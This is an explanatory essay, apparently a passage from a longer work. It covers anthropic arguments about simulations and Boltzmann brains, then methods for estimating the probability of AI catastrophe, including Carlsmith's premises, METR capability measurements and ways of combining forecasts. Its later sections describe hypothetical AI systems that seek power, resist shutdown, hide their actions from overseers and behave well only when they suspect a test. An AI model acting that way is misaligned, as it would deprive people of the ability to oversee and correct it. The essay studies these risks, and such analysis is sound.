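The usual defence of this principle appeals to bets. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people each receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 others each receive one several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the earlier century, three people win and 5,000 lose, so you should bet on the later one. Bostrom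 gives the same kind of answer to the suggestion that we might live before anyone has built a simulation. This is possible, but if everyone with experiences like ours assumed it, almost all of them would be wrong.

Brian Weatherson objects in *Are You a Sim?* that proportions stop mattering once people have information about themselves. For example, a person can be confident that she likes spaghetti westerns even though few people do. The principle therefore applies only if we have no information about whether we live in a simulation, and philosophers disagree about whether we have any. Some think that a person who sees a real table has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even if neither could tell the difference from the inside. On this view, people in an original history don't have to adopt *f* as their credence. Learning how many simulations exist would not settle the disagreement.

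Bostrom thinks the simulation hypothesis has a "substantial probability" but usually declines to give a number, partly because doing so could suggest more precision than he has. He sees no strong evidence for or against any of the three alternatives. He writes that many people tell him one of them is obviously true, but they disagree about which.

Some philosophers have nonetheless given estimates. The 2001 draft suggested dividing one's doubt roughly evenly between the alternatives, which would give the simulation hypothesis a probability of about a third. Such a division is subject to the partition problem, since listing "posthumans don't want to run simulations" and "posthumans ban them" separately would lower that probability to a quarter. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*, attributes estimates of about 20% to Bostrom in 2005 and about 25% to the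 philosopher David Chalmers in 2022.

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues for favouring the second alternative over the others. A posthuman civilisation can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation. If it creates simulated people, they may build simulations of their own, and so on, until the computer running them all is overloaded or its owners get worried and switch it off. Every posthuman civilisation therefore has a selfish reason not to create simulated people.

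This may well deter many civilisations, but the argument works only if it deters practically all of them. If one posthuman civilisation in 1,000 ignored the danger and ran a billion simulations, the average *N* would still be a million. With *p* at one in 1,000, as before, 99.9% of people would still live in simulations.

### Why random brains might outnumber people

The case for Boltzmann brains is based on thermodynamics. The entropy of a system depends on how many microscopic arrangements of its parts look the same from outside. Ludwig Boltzmann, the 19th-century physicist after whom the brains are named, defined it as

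*S* = *k* log *W*,

where *W* is the number of arrangements and *k* is a constant. A system in equilibrium wanders through all its possible arrangements, so it spends little time in states that few arrangements produce. With entropy measured in units of *k*, the probability of a downward fluctuation of size Δ*S* is proportional to

e^(−Δ*S*).

A small box of gas shows why the probability of a fluctuation falls exponentially with the drop in entropy. Each molecule is equally likely to be in the left or right half, so the probability that ten molecules are all in the left half is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. For 100 molecules, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The drop in entropy is ten times as large with 100 molecules, and the probability is the ten-molecule probability raised to the tenth power.

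The physicist Sean Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates the drop in entropy needed to form a brain. He assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons and that it forms out of the extremely cold radiation that will fill space in the far future. Supplying the energy would take so many particles of this radiation that bringing them together would lower entropy by about 10⁶⁶. Brains would then form at a rate of around e^(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that it hardly matters whether the rate is per second or per billion years.

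Boltzmann brains can still be numerous if a universe lasts long enough. Carroll compares two hypothetical universes, each about as big as the observable part of ours. One ends after 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of our universe, and the expected number of Boltzmann brains in it is practically zero. The other lasts for e^(10¹²²) seconds. Multiplying that by e^(−10⁶⁶) subtracts 10⁶⁶ from the exponent, which leaves it practically unchanged, so the second universe contains about e^(10¹²²) Boltzmann brains. Carroll's most generous estimate for ordinary observers in either universe is 10¹²⁴, so Boltzmann brains far outnumber them in the second universe, and this conclusion doesn't depend on an exact definition of a brain.

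In a universe in equilibrium, chance is more likely to produce a single brain in empty space, the smallest fluctuation that contains an observer, than a planet on which brains could evolve. In 1896 Boltzmann suggested that everything we see might be a fluctuation in such a universe. The astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw in 1931. A fluctuation the size of a galaxy needs a much larger drop in entropy than one just big enough to contain a physicist, so nearly all physicists in such a universe would find disorder around them.

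Our universe might resemble the long-lived one. Since 1998 astronomers have had strong evidence that its expansion is accelerating. In the simplest explanation, it will expand forever and never cool to absolute zero. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that such a universe would still produce no Boltzmann brains, because it would settle into a quantum state in which nothing happens. Other physicists interpret that state differently. Space could also decay into another form before any brains appear. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) describes a universe that repeats itself exactly and has relatively few small fluctuations, so that a typical observer in it appears after a Big Bang. We may therefore learn from better physics whether Boltzmann brains exist, but if they do, we would still need to work out what credence to have in being one.

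### Infinite numbers of observers

If the universe never ends, the numbers of ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains may both be infinite, and their ratio would then have no definite value. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, where a measure is a rule for comparing infinite populations.

An invented universe shows how much the choice of counting rule can matter, even when nobody miscounts. Suppose new regions of space keep forming, and the number of regions roughly doubles every era. Each region has 100 ordinary observers in its first era and one Boltzmann brain in every later era, forever. If we follow a single region through its whole history, we count 100 ordinary observers and an endless series of Boltzmann brains, so practically 100% of observers are Boltzmann brains. If we instead count all the observers in all regions up to a certain date, and then move that date further into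 the future, the share of Boltzmann brains settles at about 1%, because most regions are always young.

Bostrom proposes a measure for infinite universes that contain simulations. It considers a sphere centered on the computer that ultimately runs our simulation, and the fraction of observations inside the sphere that are of a given type. The measure is the value this fraction approaches as the sphere grows without limit. He points out that science needs some such rule anyway. In an infinite universe, somebody makes every possible observation, including wildly misleading ones, so a theory can be tested only if it implies that some observations are more typical than others.

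That is a good reason to have a measure, but it doesn't determine which one to use. A cosmologist could reject any measure on which most observers are Boltzmann brains, since it would undermine astronomy. But then the cosmologist has assumed the low probability of being a Boltzmann brain, and presenting it as a result of the calculation would be circular.

### Which observers to count

Even when all the numbers are finite, there are two main rules for reasoning from them. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers you might have been. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all possible observers, which raises the probability of any theory in proportion to the number of observers it implies.

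Suppose that two theories of the universe are equally plausible before considering observers. Theory A predicts a million ordinary observers, and theory B predicts the same million plus 999 million Boltzmann brains. The first column of figures in the table is for someone who somehow knows that they are an ordinary observer, and the second is for someone who can't tell.

| Rule | Probability of theory B, if you know you are ordinary | Probability that you are a Boltzmann brain, if you can't tell |
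|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among all observers | 0.1% | 50% |
| Self-sampling among ordinary observers only | 50% | 0% |
| Self-indication | 50% | 99.8% |

In the first row, being ordinary is strong evidence against theory B, because only one in 1,000 observers is ordinary under that theory. In the second row, being ordinary is not evidence for or against either theory, because the reference class leaves out the Boltzmann brains. In the third row, theory B starts with a thousandfold advantage because it has 1,000 times as many observers, and finding out that you are ordinary exactly cancels that advantage.

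Both rules have awkward consequences. Bostrom objects that self-indication would let a "presumptuous philosopher" rule out a small universe with near certainty, without any astronomical evidence, because a large one would contain more people. Self-sampling leads to a similar problem, which Carroll takes from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. In the example, biochemists give even odds that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If these Jovians exist, they make up over 99% of the intelligent observers in the solar system. Because you are human, self-sampling among all these observers lowers the probability that the Jovians exist from 50% to less than 1%, without any observation of Jupiter.

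Carroll avoids the Jovian problem by narrowing the reference class to observers with exactly your memories and experiences. This excludes Jovians, so your being human is no evidence about them. But the class still includes Boltzmann brains with copies of your memories, which greatly outnumber you in a universe that lasts long enough.

Pereira widens the reference class to all conscious beings. Humans are a tiny minority of the animals on Earth that may be conscious, so a random sample would almost certainly not be human. He therefore weights each mind by how much consciousness it has, hoping to make humans typical. If superintelligent AI systems were conscious and numerous, their much larger minds would dominate the weighted total. Since we are human, Pereira concludes that people will probably never create such systems. But he introduced the weights because humans would not be typical without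 them, and he admits that nobody yet knows whether humans are typical even with them. His argument therefore gives AI researchers little apparent reason to change their forecasts.

Physicists also disagree about which Boltzmann brains belong in the class. *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum* (2010) considers brains that exist only as quantum fluctuations of empty space. It seems reasonable to exclude them because they can never communicate with anything outside themselves, but then we might not know whether to count an observer until much later, when it becomes clear whether the observer has left any trace on its surroundings. The paper concludes that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to handle such cases.

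### Whether an unstable belief is an improbable one

Carroll explains why you can't show that you are not a Boltzmann brain by checking that the order around you persists. If that order were a chance fluctuation, you should expect to find disorder wherever you look next. One test would be to point a radio telescope at the sky, detect the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and check a second later that it is still there. But in a universe with enough fluctuations, most observers who remember checking twice are fluctuations, and their memories of the telescope are false.

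Carroll's own reply is that the hypothesis is cognitively unstable. If your knowledge of physics persuades you that the universe will produce vast numbers of Boltzmann brains with your memories, you might conclude that you are probably one of them. But a Boltzmann brain's memories, including those of learning physics, formed at random, so if you are one, you have no reason to believe the physics that led you to this conclusion. Carroll writes that theories dominated by Boltzmann brains "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", and he recommends giving them a prior probability of zero, or very close to it.

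Carroll accepts that such a theory could still be true. His argument shows that one route to believing it defeats itself, which makes the belief useless as a basis for science or anything else, but it doesn't show that the theory is improbable. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, gives the example of a clock that reads 8:17. If you learn that the clock is broken and shows a random time, you can no longer use it as a reason to think that it is 8:17, but 8:17 is no less likely than it was before you looked. Likewise, people who lose their cosmological evidence should go back to whatever credence they had without it. The instability argument doesn't determine that credence, so Carroll's near-zero prior is a separate assumption, which he defends partly on "pragmatic grounds".

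*Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (Page, 2017) agrees that such theories are unstable but argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. In Elga's illustration of how this could work, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you believe contains aspirin. Then you read the label, which describes a drug called Labelscramble that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you took it, you can't trust the label, but the label is your only reason to think that you took it.

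Elga argues that there is no paradox here, because the answer depends on how probable the label is under each explanation. If Labelscramble is the only thing that could have made you see those words, you took it. But suppose the drug makes people see 100 random characters, which would nearly always be gibberish, and there is a small chance that someone put the label of a random real drug on the bottle. A mix-up is then far more likely than a hallucination to produce a clear description of Labelscramble, so reading one is almost conclusive evidence that you did *not* take it. You don't have to keep changing your mind in either case.

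Nearly all Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation, would have chaotic experiences, whereas yours are coherent enough for you to follow a paragraph about cosmology. In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) express this point in terms of odds. The odds that you are a Boltzmann brain, given your experience, are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that experience is for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer. If the prior odds were 1 to 100, the ratio would have to be 100 to make the two possibilities equally likely. Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that it is below 1. If it were one in a million, to use an invented figure, the odds would fall to 1 to 100 million.

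The obvious objection is that a universe with enough Boltzmann brains contains more coherent ones than people, including more with exactly your experience. Dogramaci and Schoenfield accept this but deny that you should treat yourself as a random member of that group. They are therefore willing to believe that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains, if the physics supports it, and that they are not among them. Elga shows that if you do accept the indifference principle, you should almost rule out being an ordinary human in such a universe, because ordinary humans are vanishingly rare there. But a coherent experience is far more probable for a human in a small universe without Boltzmann brains than for a Boltzmann brain in a large one, so you should normally conclude that the universe is small, even if the astronomical evidence seems to point to a large one.

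Both approaches make it improbable that you are a Boltzmann brain, but the second does so by rejecting cosmological conclusions through reasoning alone. Both also depend on your initial credences. Dogramaci and Schoenfield acknowledge assuming that, before you learned any cosmology, you were right to be confident that you were an ordinary observer. Someone who began with enough credence in being a Boltzmann brain could follow the same rules and stay convinced of it.

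More recent work questions whether the numbers of observers matter. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that with a suitable prior for learning from experience, even observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will consider themselves ordinary. If so, predicting Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmological theory. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) suggest that it may be a category mistake to use facts about the universe alone to infer what an observer should expect. They wrote the paper as opponents, in a format meant for disputes that experiments cannot easily resolve, and they disagree about the alternative, a theory in which first-person states are fundamental and the physical world emerges from them.

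The simulation argument faces a similar objection. If we live in a simulation, the computers and physical laws we observe may be nothing like those outside it, so they seem to be poor evidence that anyone could build a simulation. Bostrom replies that either we are in a simulation, in which case the third alternative is true, or we are not, in which case the evidence is sound and the argument holds. This reply supports the claim that at least one of the three alternatives is true. It is less helpful for estimating a probability, because people inside a simulation would have little idea how many other simulations the simulators run.

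### Looking for signs of a simulation

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced civilisations, lists three kinds of findings that would be evidence that we live in a simulation: a finite grid underneath the universe, rounding errors in the laws of physics, and quantum phenomena that are shortcuts to save computing power.

Physicists who simulate particles on a computer often divide space into a regular lattice. In the best-known proposal, Silas Beane and two colleagues suggested in 2014 that if our universe runs on such a lattice, the highest-energy cosmic rays might behave differently depending on their direction, because travelling along the lattice differs from travelling diagonally across it. Bostrom answers that human physicists already use improved lattices without this flaw, so superintelligent simulators certainly could too. He also thinks computing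 the whole universe on a uniform lattice would be absurdly wasteful, since simulators would only need to give people convincing impressions of their immediate surroundings and fill in other details when somebody looks.

The same reply works against claims that a simulation is impossible. In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that ordinary computers would struggle to simulate certain quantum systems, and some journalists reported this as proof that we don't live in a simulation. But simulators could use quantum computers or fake the instrument readings. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes further, claiming that a simulation is logically impossible because a complete account of physics must include truths that no algorithm can reach. A reply, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), points out that this limits what we can prove about the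 universe. It would prevent a simulation only if getting from one moment to the next required solving an uncomputable problem, and there is no evidence that it does.

Bostrom suggests that simulators who made a mistake could also cover it up by editing the memories of anyone who noticed, or by going back to an earlier point and running the simulation again. If so, failing to find a flaw is weak evidence against the simulation hypothesis. If you give the hypothesis a probability of 20% and think that one simulation in ten contains a flaw that a certain experiment would reveal, then finding nothing should lower your probability only to 0.20 × 0.90/(0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80), or about 18%. If you think that simulators never leave such flaws, finding nothing should not lower it at all.

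A positive result would also be hard to interpret. If physicists found that space has a grid, that might simply be what space is like. The strength of this evidence would depend on how much more probable a grid is in a simulation than in an original universe, which nobody knows how to estimate. Individual reports of "glitches" are even weaker evidence, since hallucinations and faulty memories would produce them in any universe. Bostrom gives one example that would be hard to dismiss, in which a window pops up in front of you with a message that you are living in a computer simulation and a link to further information. The hypothesis is therefore testable in principle, but such clear evidence would probably appear only if the simulators wanted us to know.

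There may be a reason not to look for evidence that we live in a simulation. The philosopher Preston Greene has argued that people who discovered they were in a simulation would behave differently from people in an original history. That could make the simulation useless to anyone running it to study history, and they might shut it down. Bostrom agrees that carrying out a decisive experiment would probably be unwise, but he doubts that anyone can design one.

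### The technological premise and early extinction

Scientists can investigate some parts of the simulation argument, such as whether anyone could build enough computing power, without finding a simulator. Bostrom's 2001 draft cites estimates that the human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹. On those figures, one such computer could simulate between 10,000 and ten million brains. Neuroscientists can improve the estimates for the brain, and engineers can find out whether a computer like Drexler's is possible. It is much less clear how to test whether a simulated brain would be conscious. If it would not be, ancestor simulations would contain no observers.

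Bostrom's draft says that building such a simulation ourselves would count strongly against the first two alternatives and so force us to conclude that we live in a simulation. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* instead treats success as some evidence against the simulation hypothesis. Some simulations would presumably prevent their inhabitants from running others. The paper argues that if we live in a simulation, it is probably one of these, and success would rule that possibility out.

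The first alternative concerns the survival of civilisations, so the evidence that bears on it is of a more familiar kind. The draft abbreviates it as "DOOM" and suggests that its most natural interpretation is extinction through some powerful and dangerous technology. It differs from existential catastrophe from AI, since machines that wiped out humanity might go on to run simulations of human history. It also requires a much higher rate of extinction than most people expect. With a million simulations per posthuman civilisation, *f* is above 99.99% whether 10% or 90% of civilisations die out early, and falls below a half only if more than 999,999 in every million do.

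Bostrom notes that discoveries about such dangers should therefore affect our estimate of the probability that we live in a simulation. If we learned that nearly every advanced civilisation destroys itself, the first alternative would become more probable and the other two less so. If humanity came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, the reverse would happen. Someone who initially gave each alternative a probability of one third and then ruled out early extinction would, other things being equal, have to raise the probability of living in a simulation to one half.

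## Estimates built from technology that exists or could be built

One argument holds that AI catastrophe belongs in a different category from the simulation hypothesis because it concerns machines that companies already make. Engineers can open up, test and alter an AI system, but nobody can do this to a computer that might be simulating us. On this view, the probability of AI catastrophe can be based on engineering, much as the probability that a bridge will collapse is.

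A technology is buildable if it breaks no known physical law and engineers have a plausible route to making it. Machines more intelligent than people seem buildable in this sense. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, lists limits that apply to human brains but not to computers. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles a second. The comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think that human intelligence is the highest physically possible.

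If the technology exists or could be built, there is therefore one less reason to put the probability near zero. There is also a causal mechanism. An AI system pursuing almost any long-term objective would do better with more money, computing power and influence, so it might try to acquire them and to stop people from taking them away. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. Researchers can test parts of the mechanism in existing systems, as nuclear engineers tested pumps and valves.

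None of this amounts to a probability. Hydrogen bombs exist and physicists understand them well, but nobody can work out the chance of nuclear war from the design of a bomb. The chance of an AI catastrophe also depends on how controllable very capable systems will be, and on what companies and governments will do if that is unclear. A popular argument that such systems will be hard to control compares us to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also didn't choose how humans evolved, whereas people choose how to train AI.

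### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report then uses the mechanism to estimate the probability of one type of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in ways that nobody intended and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

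| Premise | Probability if the premises above it are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
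| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

His reasons for the individual figures concern both engineering and institutions. The 40% for the difficulty of alignment combines two opposing expectations. It looks very hard to make a system that would never seek power in any situation, especially since developers select systems for their behavior and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But a company only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and ordinary testing should expose many systems that don't.

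Carlsmith also gives only 40% to the step from $1 trillion of damage to permanent disempowerment. To take over, a system would need computers and money, and perhaps factories and human helpers, and it would have to hide its actions from people trying to stop it. Early incidents would probably lead to recalls, laws and treaties, just as nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors. Carlsmith thinks these measures could still fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from the incidents, or if cautious developers kept falling behind reckless ones.

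He describes the overall figure as "highly-unstable" and subjective, and says the premises are too vague for a prediction market. When he replaced every figure with the highest one he found plausible, the product rose to about 40%. He also says that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, which suggests he should lower his estimate. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, which may have made him too confident that they are right.

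### What researchers can measure now

Capability is the easiest of these to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that skilled people have done. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the longest horizon would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months.

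Most of METR's tasks involve software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The METR update also included tasks that need more judgement, on which models are improving but remain weaker. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Political strategy and persuasion, two of the abilities on Carlsmith's list, probably resemble these tasks more than they resemble programming.

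Some of the most relevant evidence isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports that the speedup may be twofold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see all of it.

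Even with these gaps, 65% now looks low as the probability that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. The incentive to build them is also fairly easy to observe, since companies already compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But setting both probabilities to 100% would raise Carlsmith's overall estimate only from 5.1% to 9.9%, the product of the other four figures. So progress in AI capabilities alone can't explain why he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or counted catastrophes that don't fit the chain of premises.

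The next two premises, on the difficulty of alignment and on damaging attempts to gain power, are only partly testable. Researchers can check whether existing models deceive users or try to avoid being shut down, but these models are less capable than the ones Carlsmith worries about. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as narrower claims and adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Models often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that they will behave well in real use.

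The last two premises are almost impossible to measure. Testing whether power-seeking AI could disempower all of humanity would risk causing it, although researchers can study particular defences, such as computer security. Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. Someone who expects the AI systems that take over to create a wonderful future might disagree with Carlsmith's 95% estimate without disputing any fact about AI in 2026.

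High capability could also affect the later figures indirectly. If APS systems arrive in 2028 rather than 2060, researchers will have over 30 fewer years to learn how to control them, so the 40% for the difficulty of alignment should probably be higher. How much higher is a matter of judgement and can't be calculated from a time horizon.

### Multiplying the ways that survival could fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive, and discuss four main ways:

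- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt this partly because superintelligence may not be necessary. Millions of AI systems with human-level abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the development of such systems. The difficulty is that every developer gains from continuing while everyone shares the danger. A serious accident might change people's minds, as the *Hindenburg* disaster did for airships.
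- **Alignment.** Powerful systems exist but have no goal that would lead them to destroy us. Against this, they would compete with people for scarce resources and might resist human control whatever else they wanted.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal. This has to keep working for thousands of years, although every shutdown switch and human supervisor can fail.

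Humanity survives if any one of these succeeds. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances that each succeeds given that those before it have failed, then

P(doom) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
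| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though the chances they give each way of surviving differ only ninefold. (The preprint describes this as a gap in the chance of survival, but their chances of survival differ only by a factor of about three.) A person who gives each way of surviving a chance between 5% and 25% should have a P(doom) between 32% and 81%.

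Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% on any reasonable view. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving us must also give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep P(doom) from exceeding 5%. They consider this a strong commitment, but it doesn't seem especially strong, as many people are at least 75% confident that engineers will solve safety problems before a product kills everyone. Those people may be wrong, but Cappelen and colleagues would need more than this arithmetic to show it.

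These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070 and cover only unintended power-seeking. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and also count deliberate misuse and near-extinction. The longer period could make a large difference. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 4% by 2070 but 86% over 2,000 years. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 2% each year as people get better at oversight, the total never exceeds 5%. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to rise repeatedly, because developers who have made one generation of AI safe will use that safety to build a more powerful one. If they are right, their long-run pessimism about oversight makes sense, but the history of AI development is too short to test it.

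### How the choice of steps moves the answer

If a person with no strong opinions about AI answers "50%" to every question, the resulting P(doom) depends mainly on who wrote the questions.

| Questions | P(doom) if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|
| Six things that must all happen for catastrophe to occur | 1.6% |
| Four safeguards that must all fail | 6.25% |
| Four things that must all go right for humanity to survive | 93.75% |

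This is the partition problem again, applied to steps instead of outcomes. People who have thought about AI may still avoid very high and very low probabilities on unfamiliar questions, even if they don't answer 50% to everything. Carlsmith accepts that this could bias his result. If he never assigns more than 80% to any premise, the combined probability can't exceed about 26% with six premises, or about 11% with ten.

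*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* similarly objects that Carlsmith's steps lead readers to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Answering the second question means listing the things that must go right, and such lists tend to produce high estimates of risk. The review compares this objection to one from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to see many separate routes to disaster than one long route.

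Carlsmith tried to reduce the bias by rewriting his argument with fewer premises, and again as an argument that things will be fine, while keeping his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also defends arguments with many premises, because an argument with only one or two can hide how many things have to happen, and some events do require many things to happen.

Another error comes from treating the steps as more independent than they are. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that the strong optimist or the pessimist in *AI Survival Stories* is right. Averaged over the two, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying four of these gives 6.25%. But if the technical plateau fails, that is evidence that the pessimist is right, so the chance that a ban also fails goes up to 82%. If both fail, the figure for alignment is 89%, and for oversight it is then 90%.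 The correct product is

0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 33%,

about five times the first answer. Carlsmith's figures are meant to take account of this, since each assumes that the earlier premises are true. He admits that it is hard to imagine vividly enough a world in which they are.

### Averaging uncertain estimates

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest held by the philanthropic Future Fund, argues that estimates like Carlsmith's are too high because they ignore uncertainty about each step. Its evidence is a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming someone builds AGI and excluding deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

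The essay then has a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the six. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products are below 3%, because a single low answer keeps the product low however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is an average of the 5,000 products.

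The dispute is about which average to use. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The essay instead converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product.

The choice of average can make a large difference. Suppose again that the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, so that the risk is either 0.01% or 65.61%. The arithmetic mean of these risks is 32.8%. The geometric mean of their odds, about 0.0001 and 1.91, is 0.0138, which corresponds to a probability of 1.4%. Out of 1,000 civilisations in this position, about 500 would face the high risk and about 328 of those would perish, so only the arithmetic mean gives the right probability.

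The geometric mean suits cases where several forecasters have studied the same event and their estimates contain independent errors. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends it as the default for combining forecasts, citing two large comparisons in which it did better. But he recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude each other. The arithmetic mean therefore fits the essay, which describes its results as a range of worlds, some safe and some dangerous, and says we live in one of them. One reader showed that the essay's headline estimate is inconsistent with its own results, which include a 7.6% chance that the risk exceeds 35%. That chance alone contributes at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability.

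Picking each answer from a different person also loses the correlation between one person's answers, because it can combine a pessimist's answer about alignment with an optimist's answer about containment. In reply to critics, the essayist recalculated the results with each person's answers kept together.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
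| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Most of the difference between 1.6% and 17.3% therefore comes from the choice of mean rather than from any new information about AI.

The essay is more useful for showing where people disagree. Self-described experts gave an average 76% chance that a misaligned system with the power to do great damage would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents. On the other five steps, the two groups differed by less than seven percentage points. Whichever mean is right, the essay has good reason to recommend research on whether people could contain such a system, because the answer would do more than most to show whether the danger is high or low.

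### Borrowing methods from safety engineering

Engineers who assess a reactor or an aircraft usually start with a list of ways it could fail. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) provides such a list for events in which AI kills all or almost all humans. It has five categories: killing intended by a state, by another institution, by individuals or by the AI itself, and killing that no one intended. Any such event must belong to at least one category.

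Critch and Tsimerman illustrate the categories with stories. In the story about unintended extinction, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, solar panels become more profitable than farms, and most people starve. In the story about states, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically, and a border incident grows into a world war. In another, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen after vaccinating its employees. Critch and Tsimerman want to answer people who hear about extinction and ask "But how?", and the stories do that. But the stories are weak evidence of how likely extinction is, because each detail that makes a story easier to picture also makes it less likely to come true.

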